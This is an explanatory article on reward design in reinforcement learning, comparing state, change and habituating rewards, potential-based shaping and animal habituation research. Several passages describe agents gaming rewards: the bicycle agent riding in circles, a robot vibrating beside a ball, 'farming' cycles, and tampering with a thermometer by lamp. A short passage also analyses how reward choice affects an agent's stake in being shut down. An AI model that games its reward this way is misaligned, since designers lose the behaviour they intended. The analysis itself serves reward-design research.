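# Reward saturation and habituation in reinforcement learning: whether paying for change alters what agents do

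## State rewards, change rewards and habituation: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Most designs reward the current state, so the agent receives some reward for every moment it spends in a good situation. A designer can also reward improvement, or beating a standard that rises as outcomes get better. Rewards measured against a rising standard fade when the same good outcome keeps coming, much as animals and people respond less and less to a repeated pleasure. Psychologists call that fading response habituation. A reward can also flatten out near a maximum, which is one meaning of saturation. Agents trained on such rewards don't obviously behave differently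 from agents rewarded for being in a good state, and whether they do depends on details of the reward that everyday words tend to blur.

### One room, three ways of paying

In a simple example, a room's temperature level runs from 0 (cold) to 1 (as warm as anyone wants it). The *agent* is the program that runs the heater. At each time step it reads the *state*, here the level, and chooses an *action*. Heating raises the level by 0.5, up to a maximum of 1, holding keeps it the same, and switching off lowers it by 0.5. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "heat below 1, otherwise hold". After each action the agent receives a *reward*.

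The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all its rewards from now on, and later rewards usually count for less. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end, and one can read 1 − γ as the chance that everything stops at the next step.

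Suppose the room starts at level 0, and the agent heats for two steps, holds for two and turns the heating off on the fifth. Here are its rewards under three schemes.

| Step | Level | State reward | Change reward | Habituating reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.38 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.19 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.41 |
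| Sum, undiscounted | | 4.00 | +0.50 | +1.41 |

The *state reward* is the current level. The *change reward* is the current level minus the level one step earlier. The *habituating reward* is the current level minus a *reference point*, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the current level after each reward. At step 2 the reference point is 0.25, so a fully warm room gives a habituating reward of 0.75. By step 4 the reference point has risen to about 0.81, and the same warm room gives 0.19. At step 5 the room is back at 0.5, a level that gave a reward of 0.5 at the start and now gives −0.41.

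Moving the reference point halfway to the current level is an arbitrary choice. If the reference point stayed at 0, the result would be the state reward, and if it moved all the way to the current level after every reward, the result would be the change reward. The habituating reward therefore lies between the two.

The sums at the bottom are not very informative by themselves, because an agent's behaviour depends only on how a scheme ranks policies. The change rewards always add up to the last level minus the first, because each level in between is added once and subtracted once (*telescoping*). With discounting, the change reward can provably favour the same policy as the state reward, even though the two look very different.

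The habituating reward differs between steps 3 and 4, even though the thermometer reads 1 and the agent holds at both. The standard theory uses *Markov decision processes*, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. To fit the habituating reward into that theory, the designer has to include the reference point in the state. An agent that observes only the thermometer gets rewards that change for no reason it can observe.

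### Value estimates and prediction errors

An agent that does not know how its world responds has to estimate. The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there under its policy, and the Q-value of a state and an action is the return it can expect if it takes that action first. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, trained simulated agents by *Q-learning*, which keeps one such estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step the agent computes a *prediction error*:

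δ = r + γ · max Q(next state, next action) − Q(state, action)

The temporal difference error is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the value expected. The agent multiplies this error by the learning rate α and adds the result to its old estimate. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) describes the error as how much better or worse a situation has just become than expected, and proposes that joy is a positive error and distress a negative one.

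For example, an agent might hold the room at level 1 under the state reward, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at zero. The first error is 1, and the estimate moves to 0.5. The second error is 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.95, and the estimate moves to 0.975. With repetition, the estimate settles at 10, where the error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0.

The prediction error has vanished because the agent now predicts the warm room perfectly. Learning has stopped, but the reward is still 1 at every step, so the agent still has an incentive to choose holding (worth 10) over switching off and reheating (worth 9.5). This differs from habituation, in which the reward itself shrinks and the value estimates shrink with it.

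Q-learning works only if the agent tries enough alternatives. Dubey and colleagues' agents usually take the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small probability ε, take a random one. With too little exploration, the estimates converge slowly or the agent gets stuck on a mediocre policy, and with too much, it wastes time on actions it has already estimated to be bad.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, raising the probability of actions that led to better returns. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method described in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also limits how much each update changes the policy, because large changes can undo what the agent has learned.

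### Habituation, satiation and saturation

In reward design, *habituation* is a fall in the reward from a repeated outcome because the reference point has moved towards that outcome. *Satiation* is a fall in reward because the outcome has met a need, as when the tenth mouthful of food is less rewarding to someone who is no longer hungry. Restoring the reward after satiation requires the need to return, but after habituation a pause or a change of outcome may be enough.

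A reward shows *saturation* when it stops rising past some level, regardless of the agent's history. If a heater's reward rises up to level 0.8 and stays flat above it, the agent gets no extra reward for raising the heater further, whether on its first visit or its hundredth. People who train language models also use the word for a loss of training signal, which happens when every attempt at a problem gets the same score. The learner then learns nothing from comparing the attempts, even if the score is perfect.

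Biologists define habituation more strictly. *Habituation to pain*, a review of human studies, quotes the usual definition from Rankin and colleagues (2009): a decline in a behavioural response that results from repeated stimulation and is not caused by sensory or muscle fatigue. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, require both a response that shrinks with repeated pulses and a recovery when the pulses stop. They distinguish habituation from *adaptation*, in which the response to a constant input settles back to a fixed level; a system can show either one without the other.

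By that standard, the fading at steps 3 and 4 of the table is adaptation, since the warmth there is constant. The same formula does produce habituation of a sort. If a heater is strong enough to swing the room between 0 and 1 in single steps, successive bursts of warmth give rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0.69, and a long cold spell restores the full reward. But the cold steps in between give rewards of −0.5 and then −0.63. Smart and colleagues argue that a linear system (one whose response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each) with fixed rules cannot habituate if its output never drops below zero. The moving reference point is linear, so it needs the negative rewards to habituate. An animal that has habituated to a sound stops reacting to it, whereas an agent with a moving reference point gets a negative reward when the good thing goes away. That difference could matter a good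 deal for behaviour.

### Animals that stop working for a reward

In experiments, rewards become less motivating within minutes. In *Within- and between-session variety effects in a food-seeking habituation paradigm*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues gave hungry rats a small food pellet for every fourth lever press in daily 30-minute sessions. The rats pressed quickly at the start of each session and more and more slowly as it went on. Their pressing did not decline in this way from one day to the next.

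The obvious explanation is satiation. McSweeney (2004), in *Dynamic changes in reinforcer effectiveness*, complains that early researchers settled on that label without an experimental analysis. In psychology, a *reinforcer* is a reward that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. Bizo, Bogdanov and Killeen (1998) did test the explanation, in *Satiation causes within-session decreases in instrumental responding*. They found the steepest declines in responding in the pigeons that ate the least when food was free, and concluded that satiation was the cause.

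Two tests help to distinguish habituation from satiation and fatigue. If an animal has habituated to a reinforcer, its efforts should revive when it is given a different one (*stimulus specificity*). They should also revive after an unrelated novelty, such as a noise, even if the reinforcer stays the same (*dishabituation*). A noise does not make a fed rat hungry or rest a tired one, so a revival after a noise points to habituation.

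McSweeney, Kowal and colleagues (2005) ran a version of the second test in *Stimulus change dishabituates operant responding supported by water reinforcers*. Rats pressed a lever for water in 60-minute sessions. For five minutes of a session, the experimenters stopped the water (which lowers the amount a rat drinks), gave water for every press (which raises it), or flashed lights (which leaves it unchanged). If thirst controlled pressing, these changes should have had different effects, but all three led to more pressing afterwards. Pressing also increased earlier in the session, before the change, and dishabituation in that session cannot explain this.

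Reinforcers that animals cannot consume give cleaner evidence, because satiety cannot explain a drop in responding. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, review experiments in which rats poke their snouts into a hole to switch on a light for five seconds. Responding fell within the session here too. It rose again when the experimenters moved the light from the front of the chamber to the rear or played a loud warbling tone, though both results came from work still in preparation. The rats also responded more when a poke produced light only about once every six minutes than when every poke did. Studies with food and water, though, generally find that animals respond more when rewards are more frequent. Lloyd and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that all reinforcers habituate, but a light does so much faster than food does for a hungry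 animal.

The evidence for food is messier. Bouton and colleagues found that an unpredictable mix of grain and sugar pellets slowed the decline, as expected if habituation contributes to it. But when they switched pellets partway through a session, only the switch from grain to sugar produced a clear rise in responding. Rats switched from sugar to grain mostly slowed down at first, presumably because grain was worse than what they had just been getting. McSweeney and Murphy (2000), in *Criticisms of the satiety hypothesis as an explanation for within-session decreases*, answered four papers in favour of satiation by arguing that habituation's contribution was already well established. That seems right, but satiation could also contribute when the reward is food.

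The agent in the room also differs from these animals in that its habituation is not specific to a stimulus. Its single reference point tracks the size of past rewards but not what produced them. If the designer replaced warmth with another good of equal size, the agent's reward would stay just as low, whereas a rat habituated to one light will still work for a different one.

People whose lives improve soon get used to the higher standard, and the lift in happiness fades. Psychologists call this the *hedonic treadmill*. Dubey and colleagues point out that people also compare what they have with a level they hope to reach, their *aspiration level*. In an artificial agent, the aspiration level is a reference point that the designer sets or the agent learns, and outcomes below it count as losses.

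### Optimal, learned and pursued

It takes three separate questions to work out what any of these rewards does to an agent.

Which policy is optimal depends only on the reward, the discount factor and how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and we can often work it out mathematically without training an agent.

The policy an agent actually reaches depends partly on exploration, learning rate and training time. Dubey and colleagues distinguish the reward that defines a task from the reward that helps an agent learn it. A designer can train an agent on the second and evaluate it by the first, so a reward that misstates the task may still train the agent well. Two rewards with the same optimal policy may also differ in how quickly an agent finds that policy, or in whether it finds it at all.

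Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the designer can switch off the reward and the agent will behave as before. Its behaviour in the training room may fit several goals equally well, such as a warm room, a high thermometer reading or a running heater. The designer can tell which goal the agent is pursuing only by observing it in new situations.

One possible answer to that last question is *reward-state chasing*, in which the agent pursues a high reading of the reward signal instead of the outcome the signal was meant to track, as when it warms the thermometer with a lamp and leaves the room cold. This term describes the agent's aim, whereas *reward tampering*, or wireheading, means acting on the reward channel or on what it reads. Another possible answer is *goal drift*, in which what the agent pursues changes over time, away from the goal it was given or trained on. A simple case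 would be a heater program that kept the room at 1 for months and then, after further training to save electricity, let it sit at 0.5.

An agent may leave a good outcome because the reward there has faded. If leaving was always the best policy under the reward function its designer chose, the agent has not drifted, even though its behaviour can look like drift.

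## When paying for change selects the same behaviour as paying for state

If a task never ends, the change reward and the state reward rank all policies in the same order. This holds in any environment and with any discount factor below 1, as long as the level stays within fixed limits. An agent under the change reward therefore has the same reason to keep a room warm as an agent that receives the state reward at every step, even though it gets no reward for keeping the room warm once it has warmed it.

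### The identity

Write Φ₀ for the level at the start, Φ₁ for the level after the first action, and so on. The state reward gives the agent a return of

S = Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …

and the change reward gives it

C = (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(Φ₃ − Φ₂) + …

Every level after the start appears twice in C. Φ₁ first counts with weight 1, as the level the agent has reached, and then with weight −γ, as the level from which it makes its next change. That leaves 1 − γ. In the same way Φ₂ has weights γ and −γ², which leaves γ(1 − γ). Without discounting the pairs would cancel completely, but here the subtraction comes one step later and counts for slightly less. Collecting the terms gives

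C = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ)S

The agent's policy doesn't affect Φ₀, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so any policy that maximises S also maximises C. With γ = 0.99, the difference in return between two policies is 1/100 as large under the change reward as under the state reward. Here are some policies for the room from the previous section, which starts at 0 and moves by 0.5 per step.

| Policy (γ = 0.99) | State return | Change return |
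|---|---|---|
| Heat twice, then hold for ever | 99.5 | 0.995 |
| Wait ten steps, heat twice, then hold for ever | 90.0 | 0.900 |
| Heat once, then hold at 0.5 for ever | 50.0 | 0.500 |
| Heat twice, hold until step 10, then switch off for good | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| Never heat | 0 | 0 |

The fourth policy shows how the change reward can give credit for time spent in a warm room without giving any reward during that time. The agent gains a total of 1 in two parts at the start and loses 1 after step 10. Because the loss comes later, it is discounted more than the gain, and the difference is the value of the warm steps in between. The longer the agent delays the loss, the larger this difference becomes.

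The same arithmetic explains why the agent doesn't leave once the rewards stop. If it switches off at level 1, it loses 0.5 immediately. Reheating regains the 0.5 one step later, when discounting has reduced its value to 0.495, so the agent loses 0.005 overall. Under the state reward, it would lose 0.5 by doing the same thing, a hundred times as much, as the identity requires.

The derivation holds for each individual sequence of levels, however it comes about, so it also holds on average when outcomes are random and for agents that see only part of their surroundings. Keramati and Gutkin proved a version for internal needs, in which a fall in drive replaces a rise in level. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) restates it. A reference point that moves only part of the way towards the current level needs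 a separate calculation.

The factor of 1/100 matters only when the designer adds another reward to the change reward. Suppose the heater can warm the room from 0 to 1 in one step, and every warm step costs 0.1 in electricity. With the state reward, a permanently warm room is worth (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.99) = 90. With the change reward, it is worth 1 − 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −9, so the agent leaves the room cold. In an unending task, the change reward for warming the room to 1 is worth the same as a reward of 0.01 per step, so any higher running cost outweighs it. To keep the original trade-off, the designer has to multiply the change reward by 100.

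### Potential-based shaping

Most of the literature on difference rewards concerns a slightly different formula and a different purpose. Many tasks reward the agent only at the very end, and a learner that acts at random may hardly ever get there. Designers therefore add extra rewards along the way, a practice known as *reward shaping*. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the extra rewards and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this:

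F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Φ, the *potential*, can be any function of the state, such as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. The formula differs from the change reward only by the γ in front of the new level, but that γ makes every level after Φ₀ cancel in the discounted sum. Φ₁, for example, has weight γ as the level reached and −γ as the next starting point. Every policy therefore gets a return of exactly −Φ₀, so an agent with F as its only reward would have no reason to prefer a warm room to a cold one.

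Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split F into the plain change in potential plus a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(next). At level 1 with γ = 0.99, that term subtracts 0.01 for every step the agent stays, and over an unending task the discounted deductions cancel the full reward of 1 that it received for warming the room. Rearranging the split gives a second proof of the identity. The change reward equals F plus (1 − γ) times the state reward, and since F doesn't affect the ranking, the scaled-down state reward alone determines it.

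Ng and colleagues' policy-invariance theorem shows that adding F to the reward R of another task leaves that task's optimal policies unchanged. Klassen (2016) sets out the proof in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The optimal Q-value of an action equals its expected reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Klassen subtracts Φ(now) from both sides of this equation, then adds and subtracts γΦ(next) on the right. The result is the same equation with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ(now) as the value. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The values of any fixed policy shift in the same way, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one.

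Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of shaping can give this guarantee to a designer who knows nothing about the environment or its rewards. Adding the plain change reward to another task's reward can alter the best policy, because it amounts to adding a small state reward. A designer who wants a warm room can use the change reward by itself, but one who only wants to help an agent find the exit of a maze should use F.

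F never changes which behaviour is best, but it can change the course of learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates throughout as one without shaping whose initial estimates already include the potential. Shaping can therefore help or hinder learning, depending on how good those initial estimates are.

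Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two such hints on agents that cross a small grid to a goal and see only the cells near them. They trained the agents with PPO, using ten runs per condition. In a grid with a line of lava and a single gap, agents learned faster when the potential measured the shortest walkable path to the goal than when they had no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no detectable benefit. Ten runs is a small sample, and the weakest comparison favouring the walkable path only just reached significance after correction (p = 0.0499). On another grid, some agents with the walkable-path potential and a narrower view got stuck in loops and never learned, although the theorem guarantees that looping was not optimal there.

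### Without discounting

Without discounting, the change reward and F are the same formula, and its sum over an episode is the last level minus the first. In a 20-step episode, an agent that heats the room immediately therefore earns 1 under the change reward, as does an agent that leaves the room cold for 18 steps and heats it during the last two. Under the state reward, the first agent earns 19.5 and the second earns 1.5.

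In an unending task the disagreement is worse, because the total change can never exceed 1 however long the task runs. Undiscounted tasks are commonly judged by average reward per step, and by that standard every policy scores zero under the change reward. With discounting, the two schemes still agree exactly at γ = 0.999, although the gaps between policies are 1/1000 of the size under the change reward. The agreement therefore doesn't fade gradually as γ approaches 1.

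### When episodes can end

Most training happens in episodes that stop at a goal, at a failure or when time runs out. If an episode ends after T steps, the sum for the change reward stops too, and the last level never gets its matching subtraction:

C = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ_T₋₁) + γᵀ⁻¹Φ_T

Metoyer (2026) proves the same formula in *Satisfied, Not Solving* for a reward that measures falls in an agent's needs. The earlier levels keep their small weights, but the last level has its full discounted weight, which equals the total weight it would have had if the agent had stayed there for ever.

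Suppose an agent can warm the room to 1 in a single step, and can then either stay or end the episode. With γ = 0.99, the change reward gives it a return of 1 in either case, while the state reward gives it 1 for ending the episode and 100 for staying. If someone shut the agent down as soon as the room was warm, it would lose no return under the change reward, but 99 of its 100 under the state reward.

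The change reward can also make ending the episode strictly better than carrying on. If the agent knows that the heater will fail after ten warm steps and leave the room cold for good, carrying on earns it 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.1. Ending the episode at the peak earns it 1, because the agent keeps the reward for the rise and avoids the penalty for the fall. The state reward favours carrying on, which earns 9.6, over stopping, which earns 1.

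When episode length is fixed, the agent can't choose when to stop, but the change return still puts extra weight on the last level. In a 20-step episode with γ = 0.99, the last level has about 83% of the total weight in the change return and under 5% in the state return. After 324 steps, the time limit in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, its share of the change return would be about 4%. The two schemes therefore agree quite closely in long fixed-length episodes but can favour very different behaviour in short ones.

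Whether the state reward handles endings sensibly depends on where the designer puts zero. If the level ran from −1 (cold) to 0 (warm), an agent stuck in a cold room would lose 100 by carrying on and only 1 by ending the episode, so it would have a strong incentive to quit. The change reward is the same on either scale, because a constant added to every level cancels out in the difference.

Potential-based shaping can also reward an agent for the state it ends in. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping adds γᴺΦ(last) − Φ(start) to the return of an episode of N steps. The start is the same for all policies, but the agent can influence the final state. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between a final state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first scores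 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99.

The original theorem avoids this by covering only tasks that never end and tasks with a single *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave. In Klassen's summary of the undiscounted case, every policy must eventually reach that state, and that state's potential must be zero for the values to shift by exactly Φ. Grześ extended the zero-potential condition to tasks that can end in many different states. The potential must count as zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if the same state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it. This includes the state the agent is in when a time limit ends the episode.

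The same fix works for the change reward. If both schemes treat the level as 0 in the state where an episode ends, the last change reward subtracts whatever level the agent had reached. The identity between the schemes then holds exactly again, and the agent no longer gains by ending the episode at the peak.

The repair can cause problems during learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the zero rule gives lava a potential of 0 too. Halfway along the route, an agent with the straight-line potential earns about +0.5 in shaping for stepping into lava, but only about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Dying gives no advantage in shaping over a whole episode, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds. Early in training, though, the agent has not yet learned what else it loses by dying, and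 the straight-line potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava during that period.

Later work has loosened other conditions of the theorem. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reviews proofs that the theorem still holds when the potential changes over time. It also extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the agent's history, provided the designer corrects for the end of the episode.

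### When losses cost less than gains

So far a fall in level has cost the agent as much as the same rise earned it. Designers often leave out the losses, perhaps because it seems harsh to penalise an agent that is making progress overall. Suppose that rises count in full and falls count k times their size, and that the heater can swing the room between 0 and 1 in single steps. An agent that starts cold and keeps switching back and forth receives 1, −k, 1, −k and so on, with a return of

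(1 − kγ)/(1 − γ²)

An agent that warms the room and leaves it warm has a return of 1. Switching back and forth gives a higher return exactly when k is less than γ, because an agent at level 1 that lets the room cool loses k now and gains 1 on the next step, which is discounted to γ.

| Weight on losses (k), γ = 0.99 | Return from cycling | Return from staying warm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (losses ignored) | 50.3 | 1 |
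| 0.5 | 25.4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 (ordinary change reward) | 0.5 | 1 |

With k = 1, cycling earns about half as much as staying warm, because the room is warm half the time. With k = 0, it earns fifty times as much as staying warm. This is *farming*, in which the agent repeats an event for its reward without making progress on the task. Farming doesn't require a mistake by the learner, since cycling is the best policy when k = 0.

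The threshold also depends on how quickly the agent can recover the level. If regaining it takes ten steps and the agent receives the reward only at the end, the agent gains by cycling when k is below γ¹⁰, or about 0.90 when γ is 0.99. Far-sighted agents are easier to draw into a cycle. In the two-level room, counting losses at 95% makes cycling optimal when γ is 0.99 but not when it is 0.9.

Overweighting losses causes the opposite error. Suppose a faulty heater holds the room at 0.5, and repairing it takes the room to 0 for one step and then to 1 permanently. Under the state reward, the repair is worth 99 and leaving the heater alone is worth 50. Under the change reward, the repair is worth −0.5k + 0.99 and leaving the heater alone is worth 0. The agent therefore makes the repair at k = 1, where it is worth 0.49, but never makes it at k = 2, where it is worth −0.01.

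### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known case of farming in this literature comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The simulated bicycle had a simplified vertical fork. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a popular article in Danish, Randløv (1998) reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance.

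For the second part of the task, Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On a circle with a 20-metre radius, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer to a distant goal on one half and 40 metres further away on the other. With k = 0, the agent earns a reward on the first half and gets no penalty on the second.

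Retellings have changed some of the details. Forbes and colleagues describe a bicycle-riding robot that rode in small circles and was rewarded for moving near the goal. They also cite a football-playing robot, rewarded for touching the ball, that learned to stand beside it and vibrate. That reward had the same flaw, since the robot was rewarded for each new touch and not penalised for losing contact.

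Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a short row of states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step right, stepping right and then back left earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent that repeats the pair long enough will earn more than it would by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step left, the pair earns −2 and the agent does best by going straight to the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the general rule that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero.

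Randløv and Alstrøm don't quite establish that circling was the optimal policy under their reward. They write only that their reward function "actually rewarded" such behaviour, and a large enough reward at the goal could still have made riding there the better choice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar directly compare the returns from looping and from reaching the goal in their own grid. They define a bonus that rewards any increase in potential and ignores decreases, and show that each trip round a closed loop earns half the total absolute change in potential along it. With the straight-line potential, shuttling between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns. Repeated indefinitely, it has a discounted return of about 2.0, which is of the same order as the return from reaching the goal. In 20 training runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task.

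## Rewards measured against a reference point that adapts

An agent can habituate to a good outcome and still prefer it as clearly as before. If the reference point moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome, gains and losses count equally, and the task never ends, then habituation shrinks every incentive by the same factor and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An agent whose reward for warmth has faded to almost nothing still does best by keeping the room warm. These conditions are quite restrictive, though, and a designer can easily break one by accident.

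### How habituation shrinks an incentive

Write xₜ for the outcome at step t and hₜ for the reference point at that step. The model has two lines:

reward = xₜ − hₜ

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + α(xₜ − hₜ)

The fraction α sets how fast the agent habituates. (In this section, α is not a learning rate.) When α = 1, the formula gives the change reward.

A single outcome of 1 adds 1 to the current reward. It also raises the reference point by α at the next step, by α(1 − α) at the step after, and so on, and each of these amounts comes off a later reward. The deductions add up to exactly 1, so the agent eventually pays back everything it receives. Its only gain is the delay. With discounting, the deductions are worth αγ/(1 − γ + αγ) at the time of the outcome, which leaves the agent with

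κ = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + αγ)

The same factor applies to every outcome, whatever its size and whenever it comes. The initial reference point h₀ costs the agent a fixed amount that no policy can change. Adding everything up gives

habituating return = κ × ordinary return − h₀/(1 − γ + αγ)

Since κ is positive, any policy that maximises the ordinary return also maximises the habituating return. As with the change reward, this holds for random outcomes too, provided they stay within fixed limits and the discount factor is below 1.

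| Speed of habituation (α) | κ at γ = 0.9 | κ at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| 1 (change reward) | 0.10 | 0.010 |

Far-sighted agents lose more of their incentive because they give more weight to the later deductions. An agent with γ = 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead, and a reference point with α = 0.01 takes about 100 steps to adapt, so the agent loses half its incentive.

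This section uses γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1 unless stated otherwise. An agent that has been in a warm room for a long time gets a reward of 0 for staying, but it would still lose by leaving. If it goes without warmth for one step, it gets −1 and its reference point falls to 0.9. When the warmth returns, the rewards are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, with a discounted total of 0.908 at the time of the loss. The agent ends up 0.092 worse off, which is κ times what it would have lost under the state reward.

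### Linear habits in economics

Economists use a closely related model called linear habit formation. A person's habit is a weighted average of past consumption, and utility depends on how far current consumption exceeds it. Schroder and Skiadas (2002), in *An Isomorphism Between Asset Pricing Models With and Without Linear Habit Formation*, prove that every such model corresponds to one without habits. Known solutions for investors without habits therefore convert mechanically into solutions for investors with habits.

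This conclusion is weaker than the one above because it covers a harder case. Utility in these models is usually curved, so an extra unit of consumption matters more to someone who is barely above their habit. That person can behave quite differently from someone without habits who faces the same choices. The correspondence therefore links the problem with habits to an altered problem without them. The reward x − h has no curvature, so the agent's problem doesn't need altering.

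Real habits may not be linear. In *Land of Addicts*, Chen and Ludvigson estimated the form of the habit from quarterly data on consumption growth and asset returns, rather than assuming it. The estimated habit was nonlinear, and the data fitted an internal habit, which follows a person's own consumption, better than an external one, which follows other people's. The distinction matters for an agent because if the reference point follows outcomes that the agent can't influence, today's success brings no later deductions, and the incentive keeps its full size.

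### When habituation changes the choice

As with the change reward, the shrinkage matters once the agent can also earn a reward that doesn't shrink. Suppose it can have either warmth, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or light, which gives 0.2. Without habituation, the total discounted reward is 100 for warmth and 20 for light. If the agent habituates only to warmth, the total for warmth falls to 9.2 and light stays at 20. An agent that plans ahead chooses light from the first step, even though warmth would give a higher reward for the first 16 steps. An agent that learns by trial and error might well start with warmth and move to light later, without any goal drift. The designer can again correct the trade-off by multiplying the warmth reward by 10.9, but that factor is right only for this α and γ.

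Animals habituate to particular stimuli, so a designer might give each good its own reference point. This changes nothing if all the reference points move at the same speed and the agent gets a negative reward for each good it has become used to and now lacks, because the separate rewards then add up to the reward from a single reference point. But a designer could easily score only the good the agent has just received and let the other reference points fall back in the meantime. With two goods worth 1 each, an agent that sticks to one then has a return of 9.2, and an agent that alternates has a return of 57. Alternating is better even if the second good is worth only 0.5 (43 against 9.2), although without habituation staying with the first would be better (100 against 75). Even without a second good, an agent can get a return of 29 by taking the first good on every other step and nothing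 in between, because the steps without it bring no negative reward and let its reference point fall.

Missing penalties cause the trouble both there and with a single reference point. The effect is easiest to see with full adaptation (α = 1), no discounting and a reference point that starts at 0. Here are two sequences of levels with the same total.

| Scoring rule | Levels 2, 2, 2, 0 | Levels 3, 0, 3, 0 |
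|---|---|---|
| State reward | 6 | 6 |
| Gains and losses equal | 0 | 0 |
| Losses doubled | −2 | −6 |
| Gains only | 2 | 6 |

Doubling the losses favours the steady sequence, and ignoring them favours the volatile one. With partial adaptation and discounting, an agent that has fully habituated to a steady good gains by giving it up for one step exactly when losses are weighted by less than 1 − κ, which is 0.908 here. This threshold is the fraction of the loss that the agent recovers afterwards, as in the warm room example. At α = 1 it equals γ, the same as for the heater under the change reward.

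The result also fails when the reward is capped. Suppose α = 1, the agent can raise a level from 0 to 2 either at once or in two equal steps, and the designer caps each reward at 1. The single jump earns 1 and the two steps earn 1.99, so the agent prefers the two steps. Under the state reward, the jump is worth 200 and the two steps are worth 199. Habituation and saturation together therefore give the agent a reason to improve things gradually, which neither would do alone in this case.

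### Saving the best for last

When a task has a fixed end, the agent avoids the deductions that would have come later. Without discounting, an outcome k steps before the end has a weight of (1 − α)ᵏ. The last outcome counts in full, and with α = 0.1 an outcome ten steps earlier counts for about a third. In a 20-step episode with γ = 0.99, the first outcome has a weight of 0.19 and the last 0.83. An agent with one treat would save it for the last step, whereas under the state reward it would use the treat immediately. In much longer episodes, the distortion mainly affects the last few dozen steps.

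People show a similar preference. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) reviews experiments in which people preferred rising sequences of payments to falling ones, even when the rising sequence paid less in total. A moving reference point would produce that pattern, but so would other things, such as a dislike of pay cuts.

To make up for the missing deductions, the designer can subtract 9.2 times the agent's final reference point from its reward one step after the last outcome. The agent's return is then again exactly κ times the ordinary return, minus the usual constant.

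No such repair exists for an unending task without discounting. Rearranging the update rule shows that each reward equals the latest rise in the reference point, divided by α. The sum of the rewards therefore telescopes, and every policy averages zero reward per step, as under the change reward.

### A reference point that the agent cannot observe

Habituation makes the reference point part of the state. As an alternative for people on the hedonic treadmill, the essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* mentions defining their utility over whole histories of events. Both approaches require keeping track of much more information.

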